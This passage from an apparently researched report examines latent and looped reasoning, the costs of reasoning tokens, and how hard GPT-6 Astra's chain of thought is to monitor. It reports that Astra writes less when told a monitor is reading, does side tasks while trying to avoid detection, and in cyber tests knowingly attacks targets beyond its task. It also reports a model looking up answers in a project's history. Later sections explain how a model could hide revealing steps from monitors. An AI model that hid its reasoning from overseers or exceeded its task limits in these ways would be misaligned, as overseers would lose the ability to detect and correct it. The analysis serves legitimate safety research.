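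Some practical drawbacks could offset the benefit of the small overhead. The design doesn't currently work with multi-token prediction, in which a model produces several tokens in one step, because each token needs the hidden state from the one before. Speculative decoding would probably have the same problem, since it checks several guessed tokens at once. Losing a method that can halve the time per token would matter much more than a 1% overhead. Reinforcement learning also becomes harder when an updated model has to evaluate text that an earlier version wrote, because it must first reconstruct its own hidden states. Wang and colleagues suggest approximations but haven't tried them in reinforcement learning.

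### Two ways to count the depth

Wang and colleagues write that their design adds no asymptotic depth when it generates text, meaning that the total number of sequential steps grows no faster than before. Redwood Research says the design's opaque serial depth grows with the context. Both are right, because total sequential steps and opaque serial depth are different measures.

A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens goes through 100,000 layer runs in sequence, whether it is an ordinary transformer or the full-bandwidth version. In the ordinary transformer, each hidden stretch of the calculation ends at a written token after about 100 layer runs. The full-bandwidth transformer has a hidden channel that the calculation can follow throughout, so it can stay hidden for all 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

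The model may use far less hidden depth than that. An experiment that Wang and colleagues ran for a different purpose gives some evidence. To resume an old conversation, a provider may need to rebuild the KV cache from the saved text. Wang and colleagues did this with three parallel passes, and the stored keys and values differed from the originals by only about 1.2%. The rebuilt cache led to the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions.

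Three passes can carry a hidden result across only a few tokens. If the model had relied on a long chain of dependent hidden steps, three passes should have failed to reproduce it. These models therefore seem to do short hidden calculations and return to the text often. The test covered only four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and the models were never trained on longer hidden paths. Heavy reinforcement learning on hard problems could teach a model to use more of the available depth.

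### Whether the hidden steps do any work

A latent reasoning model can get the right answer without using its continuous thoughts. Researchers test for this by removing the thoughts, or by swapping in thoughts from another question, and checking whether anything changes. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) cites three earlier audits in which accuracy stayed the same when the model bypassed its thoughts. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* also cites work in which removing the thoughts did not reduce performance on question answering. Ouali and colleagues argue that many current methods learn shortcuts from the question to the answer.

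If the hidden steps do nothing, the apparent saving comes from answering without reasoning, and a developer could save even more by dropping them. A monitor would also have no hidden reasoning to miss, although the model would still give answers without showing how it reached them.

Seddik and Fard's own audit gave more mixed results. They replaced written reasoning with continuous thoughts and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the text that followed. For example, if leaving out the reasoning shifts the predictions by 2 units and replacing it with continuous thoughts shifts them by only 0.5, the thoughts have recovered 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%, of the reasoning's effect. As controls, they used random numbers and thoughts from a different question.

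Three methods that feed hidden states or blends of tokens into a model without special training failed this test. They recovered little of the written reasoning, and thoughts from the wrong question worked about as well as thoughts from the right one. CODI and SIM-CoT, which are trained, passed. They recovered most of the written reasoning and beat both controls. CoLaR, also trained, failed. None of the six methods met a stricter standard of compression, that the thoughts hold the information needed for the output and discard the rest. The trained methods were tested only with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on grade-school mathematics.

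These findings are compatible because a continuous thought may contain useful reasoning even though the model can answer without it, just as a person can write out a sum they could have done in their head. The task also matters, since hidden steps can help more with a calculation than with a common-sense question that the model answers best without reasoning.

Repeated layers seem to contribute to a model's answers. *UpLoop* blocked the second pass from reading either the information a question asked about or an unrelated piece. Blocking the relevant information lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points more than blocking the unrelated piece in a model with 760 million weights, and by 14.5 points more in one with 1.3 billion. *SMELT* found that the second pass mostly attends to the same tokens as the first and strengthens the first pass's results. With two loops, at least, this looks more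 like refining a step than taking a completely new one.

### Monitoring without the text

If the hidden steps do matter, developers need another way to inspect them. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, from August 2026, tested several methods on the models described earlier. The researchers added a hint containing the correct answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 1,020. They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. A monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on the hint.

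Not all the models used hints at first, so the researchers trained them to. They then compared monitors that read text with probes of the model's internal activity while it writes the answer. For CODI and SIM-CoT, they also translated the continuous thoughts into words by checking which tokens each hidden state most resembled.

The kind of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or hidden. In mathematics, a model that copied a hint often gave an answer that obviously contradicted its last calculation. This happened in 79% of the cases where it relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, the corresponding mismatch appeared in only 26% and 7% of cases, because the model could easily write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. Written reasoning gave text monitors an advantage in mathematics but not on these questions.

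Probes of the model's internals did best in most settings, whatever kind of reasoning the model used. In mathematics, translating the continuous thoughts closed the gap with written reasoning, and the translations often contained numbers from the calculation. On common-sense questions, the translations were mostly unreadable. SIM-CoT's own decoder kept producing the same uninformative phrase about people, even though its training was meant to tie every thought to a written step.

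The results are less reassuring for latent reasoning when the researchers train the monitors on one set of questions and test them on another of the same general kind. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The text monitors read the written reasoning or the translated thoughts.

| Type of reasoning | Text monitor, mathematics | Probe, mathematics | Text monitor, common sense | Probe, common sense |
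|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

On the new common-sense questions, the probe's score fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, but by only 0.05 for written reasoning. A probe that works well on familiar cases may therefore be less dependable for a latent reasoner on unexpected ones, where developers most need it.

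Training the monitor also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. The researchers had these because they could run every question with and without the hint, but a developer worried about a new form of deception may have none. A language model with no special training scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems by reading the written reasoning, but the latent models produced no comparable text for it to read.

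Hint use is also fairly easy to detect without any reasoning. A trained text monitor scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems when the model gave only an answer. Finding that a hint changed an answer is much simpler than reconstructing a plan with many hidden steps. The study shows that hidden reasoning can leave useful traces inside a model, but it doesn't test whether a monitor could recover such a plan.

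### What small models can show

Small experiments can establish that a mechanism works. They show that hidden steps can replace short calculations, that looping can beat ordinary layers on a fixed budget, and that a model can carry a hidden state alongside its text with little overhead. They can also expose problems that would probably affect larger models, such as translations of hidden states that look cleaner than the underlying reasoning.

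Small experiments are a poor guide to which design will be cheapest at the scale of a leading model, because the ranking often changes with more training or larger models. Loopie's method of repeating each layer did worse than repeating the whole stack until about 1.2 trillion tokens of training, then did better. Raschka describes a looped design with a variable number of passes that did worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested but often did better at larger sizes.

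Estimates of the savings at larger scales are just as uncertain. *SMELT*'s largest runs used about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations. Extending its trend to 10²² gives central estimates of about 20 to 24% savings, but for two of the three groups of models, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 50%. *SMELT* warns that predictions for much larger compute budgets, such as 10²⁵ operations (about 4,500 times its largest run), would need training runs at that scale.

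The experiments on continuous thoughts are limited more by their easy tasks than by their small models. Grade-school problems take a few steps, all of which appear in the written solutions used for training. A leading model may spend thousands of tokens trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. None of these tests shows that a model can do that kind of search in hidden states instead, or that a developer could train it to do so with reinforcement learning at an acceptable cost.

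The public evidence so far favours designs that keep reasoning in text. Loopie went through large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the finished reasoning model still writes out a chain of thought.

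## What prices and token use show

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, but many bills have gone up because customers have also moved to more capable models and given them bigger jobs. These higher bills suggest that developers still have a reason to shorten written reasoning, which they would largely lose if it soon cost almost nothing.

### The price of a given ability

Early estimates tracked the price per token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, measured how quickly it became cheaper to match well-known models' scores on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. Across all the scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900.

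Those data stop in early 2025 and leave out how much each model writes, and longer output can offset a lower price per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for token use by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models. The researchers attribute about a threefold fall each year to better methods and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

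*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a 2026 Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also counts tokens and estimates that costs have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the report tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score at each moment. In one example, o3 reached a certain score on graduate-level science questions at $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by an average of 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

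*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices by looking at the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. It compared the listed prices of hundreds of models, adjusting for capability. On this measure, prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of that fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones but priced about the same. Models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year, and the adjusted index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

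| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to early 2025 | Price per token at a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 times |
| Zhu | Listed price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times |

A customer who checks the market every month and always moves to the cheapest adequate model might get roughly the 13-fold price fall. Few customers do that. The tests may also overstate how good the cheap models are, because developers can train a small model to do well on a known benchmark without making it equally good at other work.

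It is less clear whether the typical task has become cheaper. Zhu also multiplied listed prices by the number of tokens each model used on a fixed set of tests. Two versions of the resulting index rose and one fell, but all had intervals wide enough to include both a rise and a fall, and he withdrew the per-task result in an earlier draft. The problem was that Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in summer 2026, so he had to assume that each model had always used that many. His data also covered just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach each score. His result therefore doesn't test the 13-fold estimate.

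### Why bills can rise while tokens get cheaper

A customer's bill is the price per token multiplied by the tokens per task and the number of tasks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a month at 10,000 tokens each and pays $20 per million tokens. A year later the price has dropped to $5, but the company gives the model harder tasks that take 30,000 tokens, and runs 3,000 of them:

> $20 per million × 10,000 × 1,000 = $200
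>
> $5 per million × 30,000 × 3,000 = $450

The price per token has fallen by 75%, but the company's bill has more than doubled. Cutting each task to 12,000 tokens would now save the company $270 a month, which is more than it spent in total the year before. Each token cut saves less money than it used to, but use has grown enough that the total saving is larger.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were bigger and reasoned more. Over the same period, the cost of matching older scores fell. On the graduate-level science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

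Shorter answers don't always lower costs. OpenAI expected them to offset part of GPT-5.5's higher list price, but costs in real use still rose by 49% to 92% over the previous model, according to data from the model marketplace OpenRouter reported by The Decoder. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost three times as much per token as its predecessor and took more steps. In one set of tests, it cost more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's flagship at the time.

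The consultancy Gartner expects the cost of a typical agent's job to rise more than five-fold through 2028 despite cheaper tokens, IT-Online reports. Gartner sells advice to companies worried about such costs, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a rise is consistent with a May 2026 estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

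Token use can rise because models take on larger tasks, even if their reasoning is no wordier. A model that uses 200,000 tokens to repair a program may be no wordier than an older one that used 2,000 to explain a single function. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the cost of a larger task from the cost of doing better on the same task. Its author expects cost to grow roughly in line with a task's length at first, much as a person's wages do, and then faster as the task nears the limit of what the model can do.

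Part of an agent's bill also comes from rereading earlier material. In coding tests priced at Kimi K3's rates, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output made up about 3% of the tokens and half of the spending, and that most of the remaining spending went on cached input. Halving the output would cut the bill by about a quarter if nothing else changed. That is still a large saving, though some of the output is code rather than reasoning.

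### Whether models write less for the same task

The first reasoning models wrote far more than the models they replaced. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. With extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore produced 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

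Developers have since reversed some of the growth in token use. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The article also compares models at equal performance on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do as well in December 2025.

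Token use fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. The two models also ran at different settings, o4-mini on high effort and GPT-5.2 on low. Judging by its price and the "mini" in the other model's name, GPT-5.2 is probably the larger model. If so, the saving came with a move to a larger model at lower effort, which OpenAI found to be worse for monitoring.

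GPT-5.6 Luna's cost of $0.0004 per science question suggests an even shorter chain of reasoning. OpenAI charges about a dollar per million output tokens for Luna, so $0.0004 buys at most 400 tokens. Unless Epoch AI used a discounted rate, the model answered graduate-level questions with at most a few short paragraphs of reasoning. It may have memorized many of the answers, since the questions have been public for years.

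A more recent example is Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5. But the evidence is limited to a few pairs of models and some sellers' claims. Nobody has published a regular count of the tokens that successive models use at equal performance. Such a count is impossible for the newest abilities, because when a model solves a problem that no earlier model could, there is no earlier successful chain of reasoning to compare with. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach it.

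Some of the remaining text is clearly unnecessary. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Every model answered correctly, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens per question on average, and the amount varied greatly between models. Cutting that text would save money with almost no risk to accuracy or monitoring.

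Judging by the available token counts, models have probably begun to write less for the same task, after a sharp increase when reasoning models first appeared. Total token use has kept growing because agents do more jobs and longer ones.

### Paying for more or less reasoning

The effort settings that let customers choose how much a model reasons also give developers a reason to train for brevity. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies built these settings. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models trained with different length penalties. Kimi K3's training penalized attempts that exceeded the problem's token budget. Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalized it for each token. A customer who picks the highest setting is therefore still using a model trained to save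 tokens, and nobody has shown whether this training makes the model's longer reasoning leave anything out.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, command-line tasks and software repairs, changing only the effort setting. The models usually solved more problems overall at higher effort. On the command-line tasks, however, every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

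Luck can explain much of the reversal, in which a model solves a task at low effort but fails it at high effort. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, this will happen 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Each model attempted each agent task only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four attempts, reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that extra reasoning made any particular task harder, but it does show that a customer who pays for the top setting can't count on it to solve every task that a cheaper setting solved.

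*CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, found a larger difference between models. On 200 questions, high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini's score may have fallen because the extra reasoning brought in more details of the image, which the model then misread.

On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Only part of the increase came from longer reasoning. The agent also made nearly twice as many calls to the model, 28.4 instead of 14.7, and each call included a charge for processing the agent's growing history. Some of those calls were for checking its work, which often made no difference to the result.

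Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up answers. The project's history in the software test still contained the correct repairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked them up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked online searches for the answers, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

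Switching reasoning off could also cost more. On the easy agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning. Rereading its own history cost far more than it saved on reasoning tokens. For agents, at least, some written reasoning is cheaper than none, which limits how far developers should cut it to save money.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only if the answer fails a check. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost fell by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from having a second try, and the method needs a reliable way to check answers, such as running a program's tests. When such a check exists,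 customers can save money on easy tasks and still get a full written chain of reasoning on hard ones.

The study also estimated the cost of waiting from the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. A 131-second wait for an answer costs $1.22, compared with 21 cents for the 10,500 tokens in the earlier example. Waiting made up most of the estimated total cost for the agents tested. The estimate probably overstates the cost of waiting, because people can do something else while an agent works.

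### What customers' spending shows

Customers pay high prices when they think the result is worth it. The Decoder cites a report that the security company Palo Alto Networks ran up millions of dollars in token costs while testing Anthropic's Mythos model on its own code. In about three weeks, the model found more than two dozen critical flaws, roughly five times as many as existing methods. A single serious attack could cost more than the testing did. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) puts the average cost of an ordinary data-analysis task at $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, an open Chinese model. Customers who choose Astra for such work pay about 150 times as much, so they must value something other than a low price.

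This spending is evidence that some customers will pay for long reasoning, which can be worth more than it costs. That counts against the simplest version of the cost argument, in which developers shorten reasoning as soon as they can because nobody wants to pay for it. A company that made its best model terser and less accurate would risk losing the customers who pay most.

Some customers track their token spending, and more now have to. In June 2026, GitHub Copilot began introducing a credit system in which the cost of chat, command-line and agent work depends on the tokens used and each model's price. Ordinary code suggestions don't use credits on paid plans. A programmer can now make the same credits last twice as long by choosing a model that needs half as many tokens at the same price per token.

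Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that subscribers feel the credits in their OpenAI and Anthropic plans run out sooner with each new model. This can happen even as the price of a given level of ability falls, because subscribers tend to use the newest models rather than the cheapest ones that would do the job.

There is little direct evidence that customers leave wordy models for terser ones, though Anthropic's advertising suggests that it expects buyers to care about tokens per task. Sellers can also compete on price without shortening their models' output. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks.

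Customers mostly save on routine questions and pay for long reasoning when a mistake would be expensive. This split would be fairly good for monitoring if developers kept a separate model for each kind of work, because the long reasoning would be there to read where a hidden plan could do the most harm, such as in an agent trusted with a company's security systems. But the same model often does both, so training it to reason briefly on routine work may also shorten its reasoning on dangerous work.

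### What a token count cannot show

Suppose a new model needs 4,000 tokens for a problem that took its predecessor 10,000, and both get it right. The new model may have started with a method that works, while the old one first tried and abandoned two others. It may have considered the same things as the old model but written fewer of them down. Or it may have used its hidden states for some of the work that the old model did in writing. The cost and accuracy are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which one happened.

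GPT-5.2's price per token was nearly three times as high in the FrontierMath comparison, which may be because it did more computation for each token or because OpenAI charged a higher margin. Epoch AI notes that the amount of reasoning that models can do in a single forward pass seems to be growing exponentially, and that this could let them handle tasks with far fewer tokens. If so, part of the fall in token counts comes from computation moving out of the written text and into the forward passes of ordinary transformers, where readers can't see it.

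Tests that block written reasoning measure how well a model can reason silently. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ran such tests on 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, using 43 benchmarks. These tests can't establish that a model reasoned silently when it wrote a particular short chain, because a model that could solve a missing step silently may instead have found a method that didn't need that step.

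To tell the three cases apart, one needs the raw chains of both models and tests of what a monitor can still detect in them. If customers don't get the raw chains, only the developer can make that comparison.

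## What the architectures of released models show

A model's architecture limits how much sequential reasoning it can do without writing anything down. Anyone can work out that limit for an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights and the design. For closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders have to rely on the developer's statements, leaks and tests of the finished model.

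### Depth in open models

Redwood Research calculated the opaque serial depth of open models and found that it hasn't grown significantly in recent years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The 100-layer transformer in the earlier example has a depth of 9,300 and would need about 183 layers to reach 17,000. Developers have lengthened their models' computations by letting them write more rather than by increasing this depth.

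A few steps of latent reasoning would break this flat trend, even in a small model. Google's Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954, and nine Coconut-style hidden steps would raise it to 17,586. The flat trend is therefore good evidence that cost pressure hasn't yet pushed developers of leading open models to replace long chains of thought with hidden steps. It doesn't show whether they have made the written reasoning terser, because terseness doesn't affect the measure.

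Redwood's researchers would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one, a depth of about 34,000. They can't calculate the depth of closed models because the developers don't publish the necessary details.

Two open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have significantly more depth per layer than the others. Kimi K3 uses Gated DeltaNet. A DeltaNet layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives, instead of adding an entry to the KV cache for every token. The model therefore has less to read when the context is long, which saves money. The memory also carries hidden information from one token to the next.

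As with Mamba, this adds much less depth than full recurrence would. Over a million tokens, a fully recurrent model could take a million hidden steps in a row, whereas the depth of a DeltaNet layer grows only with a power of the logarithm of the text's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and its square is about 400. Redwood still considers the extra depth in Kimi K3 somewhat concerning. The model is a fairly mild example of a design that can cut the cost of long contexts while adding hidden depth.

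Redwood attributes DeepSeek V4 Pro's high figure to a flaw in the measure. The model runs some long sequences of very small operations, each dependent on the one before. A hundred such operations add a hundred to the depth, even if together they do far less computation than a single layer. These operations probably leave little room for reasoning, so V4 Pro's depth overstates the concern.

### Open models that loop or use diffusion

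A few released models have changed the usual design more visibly. One example in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) is Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with 3 billion weights that runs its layers twice for each token. That doubles its depth, but a model this small has few layers to begin with. At the rate in the 100-layer example, it would need more than 90 stored layers to reach 17,000.

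ByteDance's Ouro is deeper for its size, making 192 layer runs per token with only 2.6 billion weights. If each run adds about 77 to the depth, which is plausible for a model that small, the total is roughly 15,000. A small looped model can therefore match the hidden depth of much larger ordinary ones. Redwood estimates that even doubling the depth by looping would be equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. At the 22% annual growth mentioned earlier, ordinary scaling would take about three and a half years to double the depth.

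Diffusion models generate text by starting with a block of masked or random content and refining many positions at once over several steps, rather than writing one token after another. This could make better use of the arithmetic capacity that ordinary generation leaves idle, so it is another possible way to reduce latency.

Whether a diffusion model's reasoning is readable depends on what passes between its steps. In LLaDA and Dream, two research models, each step takes in and produces tokens, so Redwood counts the intermediate text as readable and the opaque serial depth stays low. Google's DiffusionGemma also carries continuous hidden values from step to step, which gives it a high opaque serial depth. Redwood suspects that even the token-only models would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, because they revise the whole passage at once and the drafts are likely to look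 garbled.

Google DeepMind's own researchers are more optimistic. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels and colleagues argue that they can often work out what the hidden values encode by examining the model's internals. Redwood welcomes the work but doubts that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and predicts they will work less well as models grow.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra's design

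The most important case is a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two days before its release on September 3, 2026, The Information reported that it used recurrent depth, another name for looping. The September post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the report, which cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development. This person said the technique improved the model's performance but also meant that it would reveal less of its thinking. The report added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more concerned about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

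Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He wrote that the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. Kahn reported that OpenAI's researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible.

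The public claims about Astra rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, which outsiders can't check |
| It loops some of its layers | The Information's unnamed source, and OpenAI's comments about limiting the technique |
| It uses three or four loops | An outside researcher's guess |
| Looping makes it cheaper to run | Inference from studies of other models |
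| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's published tests |
| Looping had little to do with that | The view of OpenAI's researchers, which others dispute |

The guess of three or four loops comes from *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, which assumes that one pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. If GPT-4 has a depth of 100 units and Astra uses its full allowance of 200, Astra could make four passes with a depth of 50 each, or three with a depth of about 67.

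Kahn reports that OpenAI used the method for only a portion of the model, which makes the number of loops even harder to infer. A model with 60 stored layers could run all of them three times, for 180 layer runs, or run 40 of them once and the other 20 eight times, for 200. For monitoring, the total depth matters much more than the number of loops. The post's author does not think a 32-layer model that runs twice is inherently harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer one, and guesses that it would be slightly easier because its repeated layers share weights.

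Pachocki's statement reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report very bad if true, but later said the change appeared to be only a minor increase in opaque serial depth. Other critics trusted the statement less, partly because nobody outside OpenAI could verify it.

### Whether OpenAI could turn up the loops

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's figure describes the model as OpenAI currently runs it. The design might include a "dial" that the company keeps low for now but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could get better performance by running Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a small amount of extra training, and whether the design would make it natural to increase the depth in a future model.

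An ordinary transformer has no such option, and each added layer makes training slower and more expensive. Some looped models can use extra loops after training, while others become unpredictable with them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which kind Astra resembles.

The cost of the extra computation somewhat discourages adding loops, unless they let the model write much less. One commentator quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* would worry much more if Astra made about 100 passes before each token, but thinks that unlikely because such a model would be hard to train.

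Still, a low setting in one model doesn't prevent a higher one in the next. Several of the safety experts Kahn spoke to or quoted worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies could adopt looping and go deeper if it became normal. Redwood recommends tracking both the greatest depth a developer uses in practice and the greatest depth at which the model would still perform well. The second figure would answer Greenblatt's question, but Pachocki's statement gives only the first.

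### What OpenAI's tests found

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the chain of thought, one that read only the model's actions and outputs, and one that read everything. The chain-of-thought monitor caught a smaller share of misbehaviour than it had with earlier models, while the one that read only actions and outputs did better.

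Astra's shorter reasoning seems to account for much of the loss in monitorability under ordinary conditions. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that the model provides less evidence because it uses fewer thinking tokens, but that a monitor still learns enough when the chain is long. Some tests showed almost no change from Sol. This explanation fits Guan and colleagues' finding that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

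Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in some tests, Astra also wrote substantially less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. The results got worse when OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, who had led the 2025 position paper on monitoring, stressed that the company's working monitors read both reasoning and actions and still caught misbehaviour reliably.

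OpenAI measures control over the chain of thought, or controllability, by giving the model an instruction about its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain. A model that can follow such an instruction might also be able to keep a suspicious thought out of the text, so OpenAI considers a low score safer. The Astra tests used more than 13,000 tasks. These are the results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

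| Model | Share of chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Because the comparison covers chains of similar length, Astra's higher score can't come simply from writing shorter chains, which are easier for a model to control. Astra also tends to write shorter chains, so the change in practice is, if anything, larger than the comparison shows.

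Astra's control over the text didn't extend to making it more informative. When OpenAI asked Astra to be easier to monitor on tests involving hacking, its monitorability score didn't improve, although asking it to be harder to monitor lowered the score. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes this as strange, since a person asked to show their work can usually do so.

One result supports the idea that hard tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks to complete without alerting a monitor. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw everything always detected them. OpenAI concludes that the model probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't need written reasoning. The test was fairly easy for the monitor because it was looking specifically for an irrelevant mathematics problem.

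The post also argues that OpenAI draws too broad a conclusion. Someone planning a revolution can use a notebook for train times without writing down the plan. In the same way, a model could write innocent-looking text for the harmless parts of a bad task and do only the revealing parts silently. It could then hide harder tasks than it could do with no writing at all.

Lower monitorability also makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment, and it may be right. But *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of OpenAI's key evidence for Astra's alignment comes from reading its chain of thought. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

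### What independent tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It measured each problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. *Astra is hard to monitor* interprets the result as a time horizon of about 30 minutes, by far the longest of the OpenAI models tested. The post gives 5 to 9 minutes as the time horizon expected from Astra's general ability.

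If the result is right, Astra doesn't need written reasoning for many problems that earlier models could solve only with it. Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity would then apply to fewer problems. But AISI warned that some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. AISI also had little time for testing and couldn't complete its tests of monitoring in agent tasks. OpenAI doesn't offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so other researchers can't easily repeat the measurement.

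A separate AISI test shows that Astra's written reasoning can still be revealing. The institute put models in simulated cybersecurity environments to see whether they would attack targets outside their assigned task. Astra completed a full attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI reported that Astra often recognized the task's limits in its reasoning and went past them anyway, so a reader could see that many of the violations weren't simple misunderstandings.

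### Competing explanations for the decline

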